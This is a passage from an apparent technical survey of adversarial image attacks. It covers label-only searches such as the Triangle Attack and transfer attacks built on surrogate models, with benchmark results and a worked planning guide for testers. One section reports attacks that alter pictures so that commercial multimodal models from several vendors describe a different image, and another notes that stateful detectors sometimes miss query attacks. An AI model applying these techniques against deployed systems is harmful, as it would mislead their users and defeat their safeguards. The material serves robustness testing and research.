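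The jump from pixel space to all frequencies makes sense if each direction contains only a few components, even though the DCT preserves lengths and angles. A direction made of three wave patterns changes the whole picture, while one made of three pixel values changes only three dots. This supports reading the unclear setting d = 3 as the number of wave patterns in each direction. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, which reports a later test of the attack, also lists d as "the number of picked dimensions".

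Wang and colleagues also tested adding a binary search back to the decision boundary after each successful plane. Longer searches lowered the success rate, especially at 0.01. This experiment used a budget of 1,000 queries, and the search might be worthwhile with a larger budget.

The published experiments don't show how much the attack gains from varying the shape of its triangles through the adjustable angle α. Wang and colleagues tried three sizes for the upward steps in α (0.005, 0.01 and 0.05 radians) and found 0.01 best. They also tried limits on its range from 0.05 radians upwards. None of these versions keeps α fixed at 90 degrees, which would turn the search curve into SurFree's semicircle.

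The settings may also be slightly overfitted to the test pictures. Wang and colleagues chose them on ResNet-18, and the success rates of the final version match the main results exactly, so they probably used the same 200 pictures to choose the settings and to run the main tests. The lead over SurFree at 0.01 is also largest on ResNet-18. Meng and colleagues measured 45.4% on ResNet-18 with 1,000 other pictures, compared with Wang and colleagues' 51.5%, but sampling error alone could explain the difference.

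### What happens with more queries

The original paper gave the first sign that the Triangle Attack stalls when the perturbation must be small. Wang and colleagues allowed each attack on ResNet-18 up to 10,000 queries and recorded how many it needed to reach a given success rate. At RMSE thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05, the Triangle Attack needed the fewest. At 0.01, it needed the fewest up to a success rate of about 50%, but it never got above 60%. It had already reached 51.5% with 1,000 queries, so the next 9,000 added less than 9 points.

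Reza and colleagues tested the attack independently in 2023, on 1,000 pictures per network. These are their median ℓ2 norms for untargeted attacks:

| Network and attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| ResNet-50, SurFree | 8.44 | 4.42 | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, GeoDA | 8.41 | 4.72 | 3.54 | 2.71 | 2.20 |
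| ResNet-50, CGBA | 6.03 | 2.55 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| VGG-16, Triangle Attack | 7.42 | 5.54 | 4.95 | 4.41 | 4.20 |
| VGG-16, SurFree | 6.01 | 3.18 | 1.96 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| VGG-16, GeoDA | 5.74 | 3.41 | 2.49 | 1.98 | 1.63 |
| VGG-16, CGBA | 3.99 | 1.86 | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

On ResNet-50, the Triangle Attack was close behind CGBA and well ahead of SurFree at 1,000 queries. Over the next 19,000 queries, its median perturbation fell by only 24%, compared with 89% for SurFree and 90% for CGBA. Its final median of 4.73 is above 3.9, the equivalent of an RMSE of 0.01, so at that threshold it would have failed on more than half of the images even with 20,000 queries. The flat-boundary model predicts this stall for an attack that never tries small angles.

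The VGG-16 results are harder to reconcile with the original paper. Here the Triangle Attack trailed both SurFree and GeoDA at 1,000 queries, whereas Wang and colleagues found it ahead of SurFree at all three thresholds, also on 1,000 pictures. Both findings could be correct, because success rates at norms of 3.9 and 19.4 don't determine the median in between, and the two attacks' success curves could cross twice. But a difference in starting points, code or query counting seems a more likely explanation.

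The Triangle Attack did better at small budgets on two other networks. With 1,000 queries, its median was 7.83 on ResNet-101 and 8.86 on ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Only CGBA-H had a smaller median on either network. By 2,500 queries, SurFree also had a smaller median than the Triangle Attack on both.

Reza and colleagues found that the Triangle Attack made a weaker start on CIFAR-10. On the PreActResNet-18 network, its median after 1,000 queries was 0.62, worse than HopSkipJump's 0.53 and SurFree's 0.43. But they ran the CIFAR-10 attacks in the full image space. If that included the Triangle Attack, they ran it without the restriction to low frequencies that mattered so much in the original experiments.

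*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports a larger test on eight ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images and the original settings. The table gives untargeted success rates after 10,000 queries at an RMSE threshold of 0.032. ViT, GC ViT and Swin are transformers, and the other networks are convolutional.

| Network | Triangle Attack | SurFree | Sign-OPT |
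|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 69.0% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| GC ViT | 21.2% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Swin Transformer | 23.1% | 58.3% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.3% | 88.1% | 95.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 63.7% | 83.7% | 95.4% |
| SENet-154 | 48.9% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 46.5% | 79.1% | 91.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 42.5% | 69.7% | 89.8% |

The Triangle Attack had the lowest success rate and the largest mean perturbation on all eight networks. On GC ViT, its perturbation hardly shrank after the first 1,000 queries. The norm averaged 33.2 over the 9,000 queries its curve covers (the area under the curve divided by 9,000) and ended at 30.1.

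In the same test, the Triangle Attack compared well with other attacks at a smaller budget. With 2,000 queries on ViT, its mean norm of 12.1 was the smallest of any attack without a surrogate, ahead of GeoDA at 12.9 and SurFree at 19.0. On Inception-v4, it came second to GeoDA, with 25.9 against 20.1. The test did not include CGBA. On ViT, the Triangle Attack also had the second-best area under the curve among these attacks because it reduced the norm quickly at first, although it ranked last at the end of the test.

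Both later tests come from researchers promoting their own attacks, so their rankings of those attacks deserve some caution. The researchers had much less reason to favour SurFree or Sign-OPT over the Triangle Attack, and the original 10,000-query test also supports their results on that comparison.

### The authors' reply and the hybrid

Wang and colleagues concede that attacks which estimate gradients may find smaller perturbations when they have more queries, but say that this was not their goal. They argue that an attacker on a real service can't make thousands of queries per image, so attacks should be judged by their results at a small budget. That is reasonable for an expensive or closely watched service, but it doesn't help a tester who represents a patient attacker, or whose model runs on the tester's own computer, where making many queries is practical.

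TAG, a hybrid proposed for larger budgets, runs the Triangle Attack for 2,000 queries and then switches to QEBA's gradient estimation. At an RMSE threshold of 0.01, TAG reached a 95% success rate with 7,000 queries, while the best rival reached 92% with 9,000.

The hybrid clearly fixes the stall, since the Triangle Attack alone stayed below 60% on ResNet-18 at that threshold. Its 3-point lead over the best competing attack is less certain, because that is a difference of six pictures if the test used the usual 200, and the comparison predates CGBA.

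Switching after 2,000 queries may also be too late. In the ResNet-50 test by Reza and colleagues, the Triangle Attack's median fell by only 11% between 1,000 and 2,500 queries, while CGBA's fell by 58%. A tester could try switching at 1,000 or earlier, or whenever the last few hundred queries have brought little improvement. The second stage could equally be CGBA or SurFree, because both need only a misclassified image to start.

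### Newer networks and a defended one

Meng and colleagues tested the original Triangle Attack (TA) with 1,000 queries and TARL, their variant that adjusts α by reinforcement learning, with 500. They used 1,000 images per network and added several networks to the original five. ViT-B and ViT-L are a medium-sized and a large vision transformer. BiT-M is a large pre-trained convolutional network, and Vision Mamba compresses image data step by step instead of comparing all patches with one another. The last two rows are CIFAR-10 networks, the second of them adversarially trained with the help of a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

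| Network | TA, 0.1 | TARL, 0.1 | TA, 0.05 | TARL, 0.05 | TA, 0.01 | TARL, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 98.1% | 97.7% | 86.6% | 82.8% | 39.6% | 32.3% |
| ViT-L | 79.1% | 76.1% | 51.1% | 46.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| BiT-M | 75.2% | 70.7% | 53.6% | 48.9% | 18.4% | 16.5% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 87.1% | 72.2% | 67.7% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-164 (CIFAR-10) | 88.4% | 88.3% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
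| Adversarially trained (CIFAR-10) | 63.1% | 61.0% | 20.3% | 19.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

The Triangle Attack's high success rates in the original paper don't carry over to every network. At 0.05, it succeeded on 82% to 93% of pictures for the five original networks, but on only about half for ViT-L and BiT-M. The VGG-16 and ResNet-18 rates are therefore not a reliable forecast for a large modern model.

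Results for the same network also differ between papers. In the original test, Inception-v3 was the hardest of the five networks to attack, with a success rate of 30% at 0.01. Meng and colleagues measured 46.6% on it, the highest rate among their nine ImageNet networks. Different weights, image sizes or ways of choosing the pictures might explain the gap of nearly 17 points, which is too large to be sampling error.

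On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate at an RMSE of 0.05 was 55.6% on the undefended network and 20.3% on the adversarially trained one. The two networks have different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole drop. The attack may also have run with unsuitable settings. On the undefended network, only 5.3% of images had a perturbation below an RMSE of 0.01, which is an ℓ2 norm of 0.55 on CIFAR-10. With the same number of queries, Reza and colleagues found median ℓ2 norms of 0.62 and 0.95 on two other undefended networks, which implies that the attack did far better there.

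One possible cause is the frequency limit. On a 32 × 32 image, keeping a tenth of the width and height leaves only about 3 × 3 wave patterns per colour. The 2025 test of eight ImageNet networks also included CIFAR-10, with the limit raised to 30%. If Meng and colleagues kept the ImageNet value of 10%, their CIFAR-10 figures understate what the attack can do, and the low success rate on the defended network is weak evidence that the defence works.

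### Does TARL halve the queries?

Meng and colleagues say that TARL matches the Triangle Attack with half the queries. On the nine ImageNet networks, TARL's success rate with 500 queries was on average 1.1 points lower at RMSE 0.1, 3.1 points lower at 0.05 and 4.4 points lower at 0.01.

These figures would support the claim if the Triangle Attack needed all 1,000 queries to get its results. The tables don't include a run of the Triangle Attack with 500 queries, but it would probably do nearly as well. In the Tencent test, its counts at 500 and 1,000 queries were identical for the 0.1 and 0.05 thresholds, and were 12 and 13 for 0.01. That difference of one picture in 20 is 5 percentage points, about the same as TARL's average shortfall at that threshold. Twenty pictures are too few to be conclusive, but the other tests also show the attack making most of its progress early. TARL's results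 could therefore come entirely from the parts it shares with the Triangle Attack.

A fair test would run both attacks on the same images and record each attack's success rate at 500 and 1,000 queries. It should also include a version of the Triangle Attack with α fixed, to check whether learning the angle helps.

Meng and colleagues also report that TARL beat the Triangle Attack by 0.2 to 0.9 points on every ImageNet network at an RMSE threshold of 0.5. That threshold is too loose to test anything useful. With pixel values from 0 to 1, replacing any image with uniform mid-grey changes each value by at most 0.5, so an attack could erase the picture and stay within the threshold.

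They write that, on the original 200 pictures, TARL outperformed all other methods on three of the five networks at 0.1, but their table shows it tied with the Triangle Attack on those three, at 100%, 96.5% and 100%. The other attacks in that comparison all predate CGBA.

### Where the attack ranks now

Researchers working on label-only attacks now usually rank other attacks above the Triangle Attack. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which deals with untargeted attacks, calls CGBA's results state of the art. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) describes CGBA and CGBA-H as the current state of the art. In 2026 Liu and colleagues called ADBA the state of the art for untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ threshold, and singled out a newer attack, TtBA, among those that estimate the normal vector. These judgements come from reviews of earlier work,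 and new measurements of the Triangle Attack would be stronger evidence.

The measurements that exist put it behind CGBA-H even at its best budget. With 1,000 queries, Reza and colleagues found these median norms:

| Network | Triangle Attack | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.26 | 5.78 |
| VGG-16 | 7.42 | 3.93 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.83 | 7.19 |
| ViT | 8.86 | 8.35 |

The gaps are small on three of the four networks, and CGBA-H is Reza and colleagues' own attack. The Triangle Attack is therefore still competitive, though probably not the best choice, for an untargeted test on ImageNet-sized pictures with an ℓ2 threshold and about 1,000 queries. From 2,500 queries upwards, SurFree and CGBA had smaller medians on all four networks, and the Triangle Attack makes sense only as the first stage of a hybrid. With 200 queries it may still lead, but the direct evidence comes from a test that used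 20 pictures sent to Tencent and did not include CGBA.

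## Transfer attacks and how they differ

A transfer attack builds an adversarial example on a surrogate model and sends the target model only the finished image. This can work because an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others that perform the same task.

### Building the example on a surrogate

The tester first chooses a surrogate. For everyday photographs, a public ImageNet classifier will do. For an unusual task, the tester may have to train one. Papernot and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017) by sending artificial inputs to the target and training a surrogate on the labels it returned. Each label requires a query, but the tester can reuse the trained surrogate for any number of images.

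The tester then sets a perturbation threshold ε, usually in the ℓ∞ norm, and changes the image to raise the surrogate's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Let f′ be the surrogate, L its loss and y the correct label. Starting from the benign input, the tester repeats this update:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(f′(x_t), y)))

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇L for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The clip function pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid range. For a targeted attack, the tester replaces y with the target class and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that class.

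*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a perturbation limit ε of 16/255, a step size α of 1.6/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a value of 100 ends at 116 if its gradient is positive in all ten steps, and at 106.4 if it is positive in seven and negative in three. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case of a single step of size ε.

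### Known success or known size

Once a label-only search has found a starting point, the tester has an image that the target model misclassifies, and the only uncertainty is how small the perturbation can get. A transfer attack instead fixes the maximum size in advance, for example at an ℓ∞ norm of 16/255, and the tester has to submit the image to learn whether the target misclassifies it. If the target returns the correct label, the tester can't tell how close the image came to the decision boundary.

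A failed label-only search also provides more information about the target than a failed transfer attack. Suppose a search ends with a perturbation of length 10, and the threshold is 5. The search has failed, but it has shown that the boundary is at most 10 away from the benign input. A failed transfer attack gives no such limit. It shows only that a perturbation built on one surrogate didn't work, so a low transfer success rate is weak evidence that the target is robust.

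### What each refinement adds

Repeating the gradient step makes the attack much stronger against the surrogate but can make it weaker against other networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues built examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures. A single step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of them and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The ten-step examples had overfitted to ResNet-50, meaning that they relied on peculiarities that other networks don't share.

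Most refinements try to reduce this overfitting. Momentum does it by carrying earlier gradients forward:

g_{t+1} = μg_t + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attack then takes the sign of g_{t+1} instead of the sign of the latest gradient. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, stops one large gradient from dominating, and μ sets how much of the previous running total to keep. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1. The running totals are 3, 5 and 4, all positive, so the attack keeps increasing the pixel value, whereas the plain update would decrease it at the third step.

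Zheng and colleagues found that several momentum attacks did best with exactly 10 steps and got worse with more, because old gradients piled up. Reducing the step size largely solved the problem. Most attacks without momentum levelled off at about 50 steps.

Input transformations change the image before each gradient calculation. The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) resizes it at random and pads it back to a fixed size. This favors perturbations that work across many versions of the image over those that work only when the pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's filters. Newer methods transform parts of the image separately. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), for example, cuts the image into blocks and applies a different transformation to each.

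Surrogate tuning changes the surrogate model instead of the image. The Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA) retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. Following these gradients makes the image look less like its original class in general, not just to the surrogate. The Bayesian Attack retrains the surrogate to produce many slightly different versions and attacks them together. Both methods need extra computation before the attack starts.

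An ensemble averages the outputs or losses of several separately trained surrogates. A change that helps against only one of them has little effect on the average, so the attack favours weaknesses the surrogates share.

The table shows success rates from Wang, Ge and colleagues' untargeted tests at an ℓ∞ threshold of 16/255. The surrogate is ResNet-50, except in the ensemble row, which uses four convolutional networks. The transformation, tuning and ensemble methods include momentum by default. The middle column shows the average success rate across four vision transformers.

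| Attack | VGG-16 | Four transformers | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 54.6% | 16.0% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 36.5% | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Random resizing (DIM) | 71.0% | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Ensemble of four | Used as surrogate | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| Surrogate tuning (DRA) | 96.8% | 82.0% | 70.8% |
| Transformations plus random perturbations (OPS) | 98.8% | 94.8% | 60.9% |

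With the same surrogate and threshold, success on the transformers ranged from 12% to 95% depending on the method. A tester who runs only the basic ten-step attack could easily conclude that a model is robust when the attack was weak.

The last column needs careful reading because the success formula counts every altered image that the model gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong unaltered. Adversarially trained models mislabel more unaltered images than other models do. One ResNet-50 of this kind that Zheng and colleagues used mislabels 36% of unaltered ImageNet validation pictures. The first four attacks in the table differ greatly in strength but all score about 40% on the adversarially trained model, so most of that 40% is probably images the model would have got wrong anyway. DRA and OPS clearly cause errors beyond those.

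### Why examples transfer

Classifiers trained on similar images rely on similar features, including faint patterns that people don't notice. A perturbation that makes one model misclassify an image by disturbing those patterns therefore tends to work on another. In geometric terms, the two models' decision boundaries have partly similar orientations near that image.

The similarity doesn't have to be close. Suppose the target's boundary is flat and lies at distance h from the benign input. A perturbation of length ℓ crosses it if

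ℓ · c ≥ h

where c is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal vector. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation that changes every value by 16/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 24.3. Reza and colleagues' CGBA attack found the boundary of ResNet-50 within 0.59 of half the test images. To cross at that distance, a transferred perturbation needs a cosine of only 0.024, which means it can be almost 89 degrees away from the ideal direction.

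A random pattern of pluses and minuses has a typical cosine of about 0.0026, so it would move the image only 0.06 towards the boundary. The surrogate's direction needs a cosine roughly ten times larger. Real boundaries curve over distances as long as 24, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they help explain why transfer works well at loose thresholds, since halving the threshold doubles the cosine needed.

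Zheng and colleagues tested the idea of shared weaknesses more directly. For each of 12 networks, they trained a generative model to describe which perturbations were likely to fool it, then measured how much these descriptions differed between networks. Attacks transferred at high rates between networks with similar descriptions. This measure could help a tester choose surrogates, but calculating it for a target network takes either many queries or access to the network itself.

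### Why they fail

Architecture affects transfer but doesn't predict it reliably. Zheng and colleagues' 12 networks came from four families, two convolutional (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformer-based (ViT and Swin). Examples transferred to a noticeable degree within every family. Results between families were mixed, with high transfer between ConvNeXt and Swin despite their different architectures. A tester who knows only that the target is a transformer therefore can't be sure that a transformer is the best surrogate.

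Differences in training method can block transfer between networks with the same architecture. Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, and found that transfer between the two kinds was generally very low. The best surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, not the ordinary ResNet-50. The adversarially trained networks respond mainly to image frequencies that have little effect on the ordinary ones.

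Tests that use only ordinary surrogates can therefore make adversarial training look better than it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates the size of this error by treating the attack as a game in which the attacker may choose a defended surrogate. Having that choice multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 2.15 on ImageNet (an increase of 4.2 percentage points) and by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 (12.6 points). Tests should include at least one adversarially trained surrogate if the target may be adversarially trained.

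Transfer attacks can also fail because the surrogate and target have different training data or label sets. A surrogate may distinguish "baseball" from other balls, while the target labels them all "sports". A perturbation can then change the surrogate's label without changing the target's output.

Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones because the perturbation has to push the image into one region of the target model's input space, and that region may be different for the surrogate. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, one targeted method succeeded on 100% of images against the surrogate and 0.9% against a vision transformer.

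The next table compares untargeted and targeted versions of the same five attacks, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ℓ∞ threshold of 16/255. The rates are averages over the same four transformers. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10.

| Attack | What it changes | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine at each step | 80% | 74% |
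| DeCoWA | Warps the image | 70% | 31% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 77% | 30% |
| OPS | Combines transformations with random perturbations | 95% | 23% |
| STM | Mixes in other visual styles | 72% | 14% |

OPS, the best untargeted attack, came only fourth in the targeted test, so a tester can't assume that a method's strength in untargeted attacks carries over to targeted ones. L2T loses little in the targeted test. Its success rate averaged 57% over all 13 models, including the surrogate, compared with 41% for the best transformation method designed specifically for targeted attacks. Against the adversarially trained model, however, L2T's targeted success rate was 0.2%.

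### How BlackboxBench ranks the attacks

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, BlackboxBench, covers 30 transfer methods from 2023 and earlier. They tested the methods on ImageNet against 17 target models, 14 trained normally and 3 adversarially. The surrogate was ResNet-50, except in ensemble attacks, which used five networks. The perturbation limit was an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 or an ℓ2 norm of 3 for untargeted attacks, and twice those values for targeted ones.

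SIA was the best untargeted attack and the Bayesian Attack the best targeted one. They differed little from each other, but both were well ahead of the other methods in all four settings. As a group, methods that tune the surrogate did best.

For targeted attacks, Zheng and colleagues doubled the thresholds, allowed more steps and used a loss function suited to the task, but most methods still failed to produce the target class. Surrogate tuning narrowed the gap considerably, which fits the idea that the main obstacle is overfitting to one network.

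They also combined 15 of the methods in 98 pairs and ran untargeted tests at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.03. Pairs that included SIA had an average success rate of 75.1%. The best pair, SIA with an ensemble that averages the surrogates' raw outputs, averaged 78.5%. SIA with another ensemble method, CWA, reached 77.1%.

The 78.5% figure overstates what to expect on an unknown model, because all five surrogates in the ensemble are also among the 17 targets. If the attack succeeded on nearly every image for those five, its average on the other 12 was about 70%:

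(17 × 78.5 − 5 × 100) / 12 = 69.5

That is still a high rate for a threshold of 0.03, which is about half the 16/255 that Wang, Ge and colleagues allowed, especially since 3 of the 12 models are adversarially trained.

The threshold also affects the ranking. Zheng and colleagues put SIA ahead of DRA at 0.03, but at 16/255 (0.063) Wang, Ge and colleagues found DRA ahead, averaging 86% to SIA's 71%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that DRA's success rate drops more steeply than most at tight thresholds because it is designed to change what the picture appears to show, which takes a larger perturbation. A tester should therefore choose a method from results at a threshold similar to their own.

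Newer methods aren't always better. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, several later gradient methods did worse than the older VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from around the current image. AI-FGTM, for example, had an average success rate of 36%, compared with 53% for VMI-FGSM. The team blames unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong earlier attacks.

### Commercial vision services

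Tests on downloaded networks omit much of what makes a real service hard to attack, such as unknown training data and a different list of labels. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four commercial services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They applied 180 combinations of surrogate and attack algorithm to 200 pictures from ten ImageNet classes, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples.

The services return several labels with confidence scores, so Mao and colleagues had to define what counted as an error. For each class, they listed by hand which of the service's labels were correct. An untargeted attack succeeded if none of these appeared with a confidence above 50% for Amazon and Google, or 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. A targeted attack succeeded if a label matching the surrogate's wrong answer appeared above the same threshold, even if the correct label was also returned.

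These are the average success rates over all the combinations that used a ResNet surrogate:

| Service | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The averages are low partly because some of the algorithms look for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate. The resulting image lies just beyond the surrogate's boundary, so it can fail to fool the target if the target's boundary is slightly further away. Choosing a better algorithm helped more than any change to the surrogate. The single-step method's untargeted success rate was about 7 percentage points higher than its iterative version's. Later tests without momentum showed the same pattern.

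More realistic surrogates didn't always help. Pretraining surrogates on all of ImageNet made them more accurate, but it lowered untargeted success by about 2 points and raised targeted success by about 2 points. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version did better than shallower and deeper ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

One of their experiments raises doubts about what some of these successes mean. They shifted every pixel value by 0.1, up or down at random, and drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. This method used no gradients, yet it succeeded on 39.1% of images against Google, 36.7% against Baidu, 25.4% against Alibaba and 16.5% against Amazon. All four rates are well above the averages in the table. At this threshold, heavy noise alone can make a service drop the correct label, so a tester should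 run random noise of the same size as a control.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, since both the services and the attacks have changed. Mao and colleagues also warn against ranking the services by these results, because the results depend on ten classes and a hand-made list of labels.

### Models that describe images in words

Recent transfer research has turned to multimodal language models, which answer questions about a picture in sentences rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. The attacker usually picks a second picture and tries to make the model describe that one instead. The surrogates are often public image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The attacker then changes the first picture until its numbers resemble those of the second.

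Several 2026 papers report high success rates on closed commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7, so the update did not visibly protect against this attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 image pairs on each of five models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its attack, IAU-FOA, averaged 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. Its lead over the stronger of two earlier attacks ranged from 7 points on Claude to 31 on one of the GPT models.

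These are targeted attacks, which transferred poorly between ImageNet classifiers, but the success rates aren't directly comparable. A targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds only if the classifier returns one exact label out of 1,000. A description can match the second picture fully or only in part, so someone has to decide how close a match counts as success. A lenient rule gives a higher success rate for the same answers. Both papers also report an average similarity score, which was 54.2% for IAU-FOA. Comparing rates between papers requires knowing who or what judged the answers and where the cut-off lay.

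Overfitting to the surrogate is a problem here too. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks transfer poorly because they use only the surrogate's final layer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, point to a different problem, that models rely on different parts of the same picture. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of the picture, has a language model describe what remains, and identifies the parts whose removal changes the description most. It then concentrates the perturbation on those parts, using gradients from a group of public surrogates.

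An attempt counts as a success when the target's answer describes the content of the second picture rather than the first. VISTA succeeded on up to 93% of attempts against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when an open model supplied the descriptions, so that the attack sent the target no queries before the final test. It succeeded on up to 97% when the target itself supplied them. Both figures are best results rather than averages, so the 4-point difference is a poor measure of how much the queries helped.

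Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels for the altered pictures. That corresponds to an RMSE below 0.032, about the same as the threshold Xu and colleagues use for label-only attacks.

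## Choosing between queries, transfer and a combination

A tester can usually choose between a label-only search, a transfer attack and a combination of the two by answering five questions about the test.

### How many queries can the tester send?

If the tester can't query the target model before submitting the finished images, transfer is the only option. It is also the natural choice with fewer than about ten queries per image, because a single binary search can use about ten, while a transfer attack can use each query to try a different finished image.

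Searches become practical at about 50 queries per image if the threshold is loose, as Liu and colleagues' frequency-pattern attack shows. With 1,000 queries or more, the better searches succeed on most images against an ordinary classifier, unless the threshold is very tight.

An operator who watches for attacks can lower the practical limit on queries. A search sends many slightly different versions of one image, and a stateful defence looks for them by comparing each query with earlier ones. A transfer attack may send only one version, so it has an advantage against a closely watched service. But such defences don't catch every search. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a stateful defence, detected none of their attacks.

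### Does the tester have a similar surrogate?

According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), one drawback of transfer attacks is that the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's. If no public classifier was trained on similar data, as may happen with medical scans or factory X-rays, searching with queries alone may be simpler than training a surrogate.

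A similar architecture helps less reliably, so measuring transfer is better than guessing. Testing 50 transferred images takes one query each and gives the success rate to within about 14 percentage points. If the rate is near zero at a loose threshold, the surrogate may also be a poor guide for a search.

### Must the perturbation be as small as possible?

A transfer attack tests one size of perturbation at a time. A tester who wants the smallest perturbation for each image must search for it, but can start from a transferred example. A binary search on the line between that example and the benign input gives a first estimate in about ten queries.

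Tight thresholds also make transfer less likely to work. Zheng and colleagues found that success fell at a similar rate for most transfer methods as the threshold tightened, but faster for DRA and three methods like it (FIA, NAA and IAA).

Query and transfer attacks often use very different thresholds. A transferred example that changes every value by 16/255 has an RMSE about six times a threshold of 0.01. To meet that threshold, the tester would have to limit each change to about 2.5/255.

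### Is the attack targeted?

Targeted attacks need many queries without a surrogate. Yuan and colleagues' GuidedRay attack, given one picture of the target class, succeeded on only 25% of ImageNet images after 1,000 queries, even at a loose threshold.

Collecting more pictures of the target class can help more than making more queries. With 30 pictures, GuidedRay reached a success rate of 51% after 1,000 queries, compared with 40% after 5,000 queries with one picture. The first few pictures help most. At 5,000 queries, three pictures raised the success rate to 58%, and ten raised it to 71%.

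A targeted test with very few queries has to rely on transfer. The choice of transfer method matters a lot because few methods transfer well to a chosen class.

### Must the tester confirm each success on the target?

A label-only search tests its examples on the target as it runs, while a transferred example takes one query to confirm. If the rules of the test forbid that query, the tester can only estimate the success rate from other models, and success rates vary widely between targets.

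Some testers submit several versions of each image and count a success if any of them works. With five versions, this is an attack with a budget of five queries, and the tester should report it that way.

### A worked example for 200 images

When the tester has both a surrogate and a reasonable query budget, it usually makes sense to try transfer first and search only on the images where it fails. For a test with 200 images and a budget of 1,000 queries per search, searching on every image takes up to 200,000 queries.

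If transfer fools the target on 40% of the images, the tester spends 200 queries to find those 80 successes. The other 120 images go to the search, which uses up to 120,000 more. The total is 120,200. For N images, a transfer success rate p and a search budget Q, the maximum is:

N + N(1 − p)Q

The extra query saves queries on average if p is greater than 1/Q, which here is one image in 1,000. The same rule applies to a second attempt with a different surrogate, where p is the success rate on the remaining images.

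This calculation overstates the saving if the search stops as soon as it succeeds. Images on which transfer succeeds probably tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where a search would also succeed quickly. In Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, RayS succeeded on 51% of images within 200 queries. If the 80 images are among these, transfer saves at most 16,000 queries rather than 80,000.

The threshold can make a bigger difference. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the transfer method FOA-Attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash at three ℓ∞ thresholds. It succeeded on 84% of images at 16/255, 42% at 8/255 and 12% at 4/255. In the next table, we assume that the 40% in the example was measured at 16/255 and falls in the same proportion at the smaller thresholds.

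| Threshold for the test | Transfer success | Images left to search | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 40% | 120 | 120,200 |
| 8/255 | 20% | 160 | 160,200 |
| 4/255 | 6% | 188 | 188,200 |

At a limit of 4/255, transfer saves only 6% of the queries, and the tester must build new examples within that tighter limit. The 80 examples that worked at 16/255 no longer count as successes, but a search can still start from them.

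### Letting a surrogate guide the search

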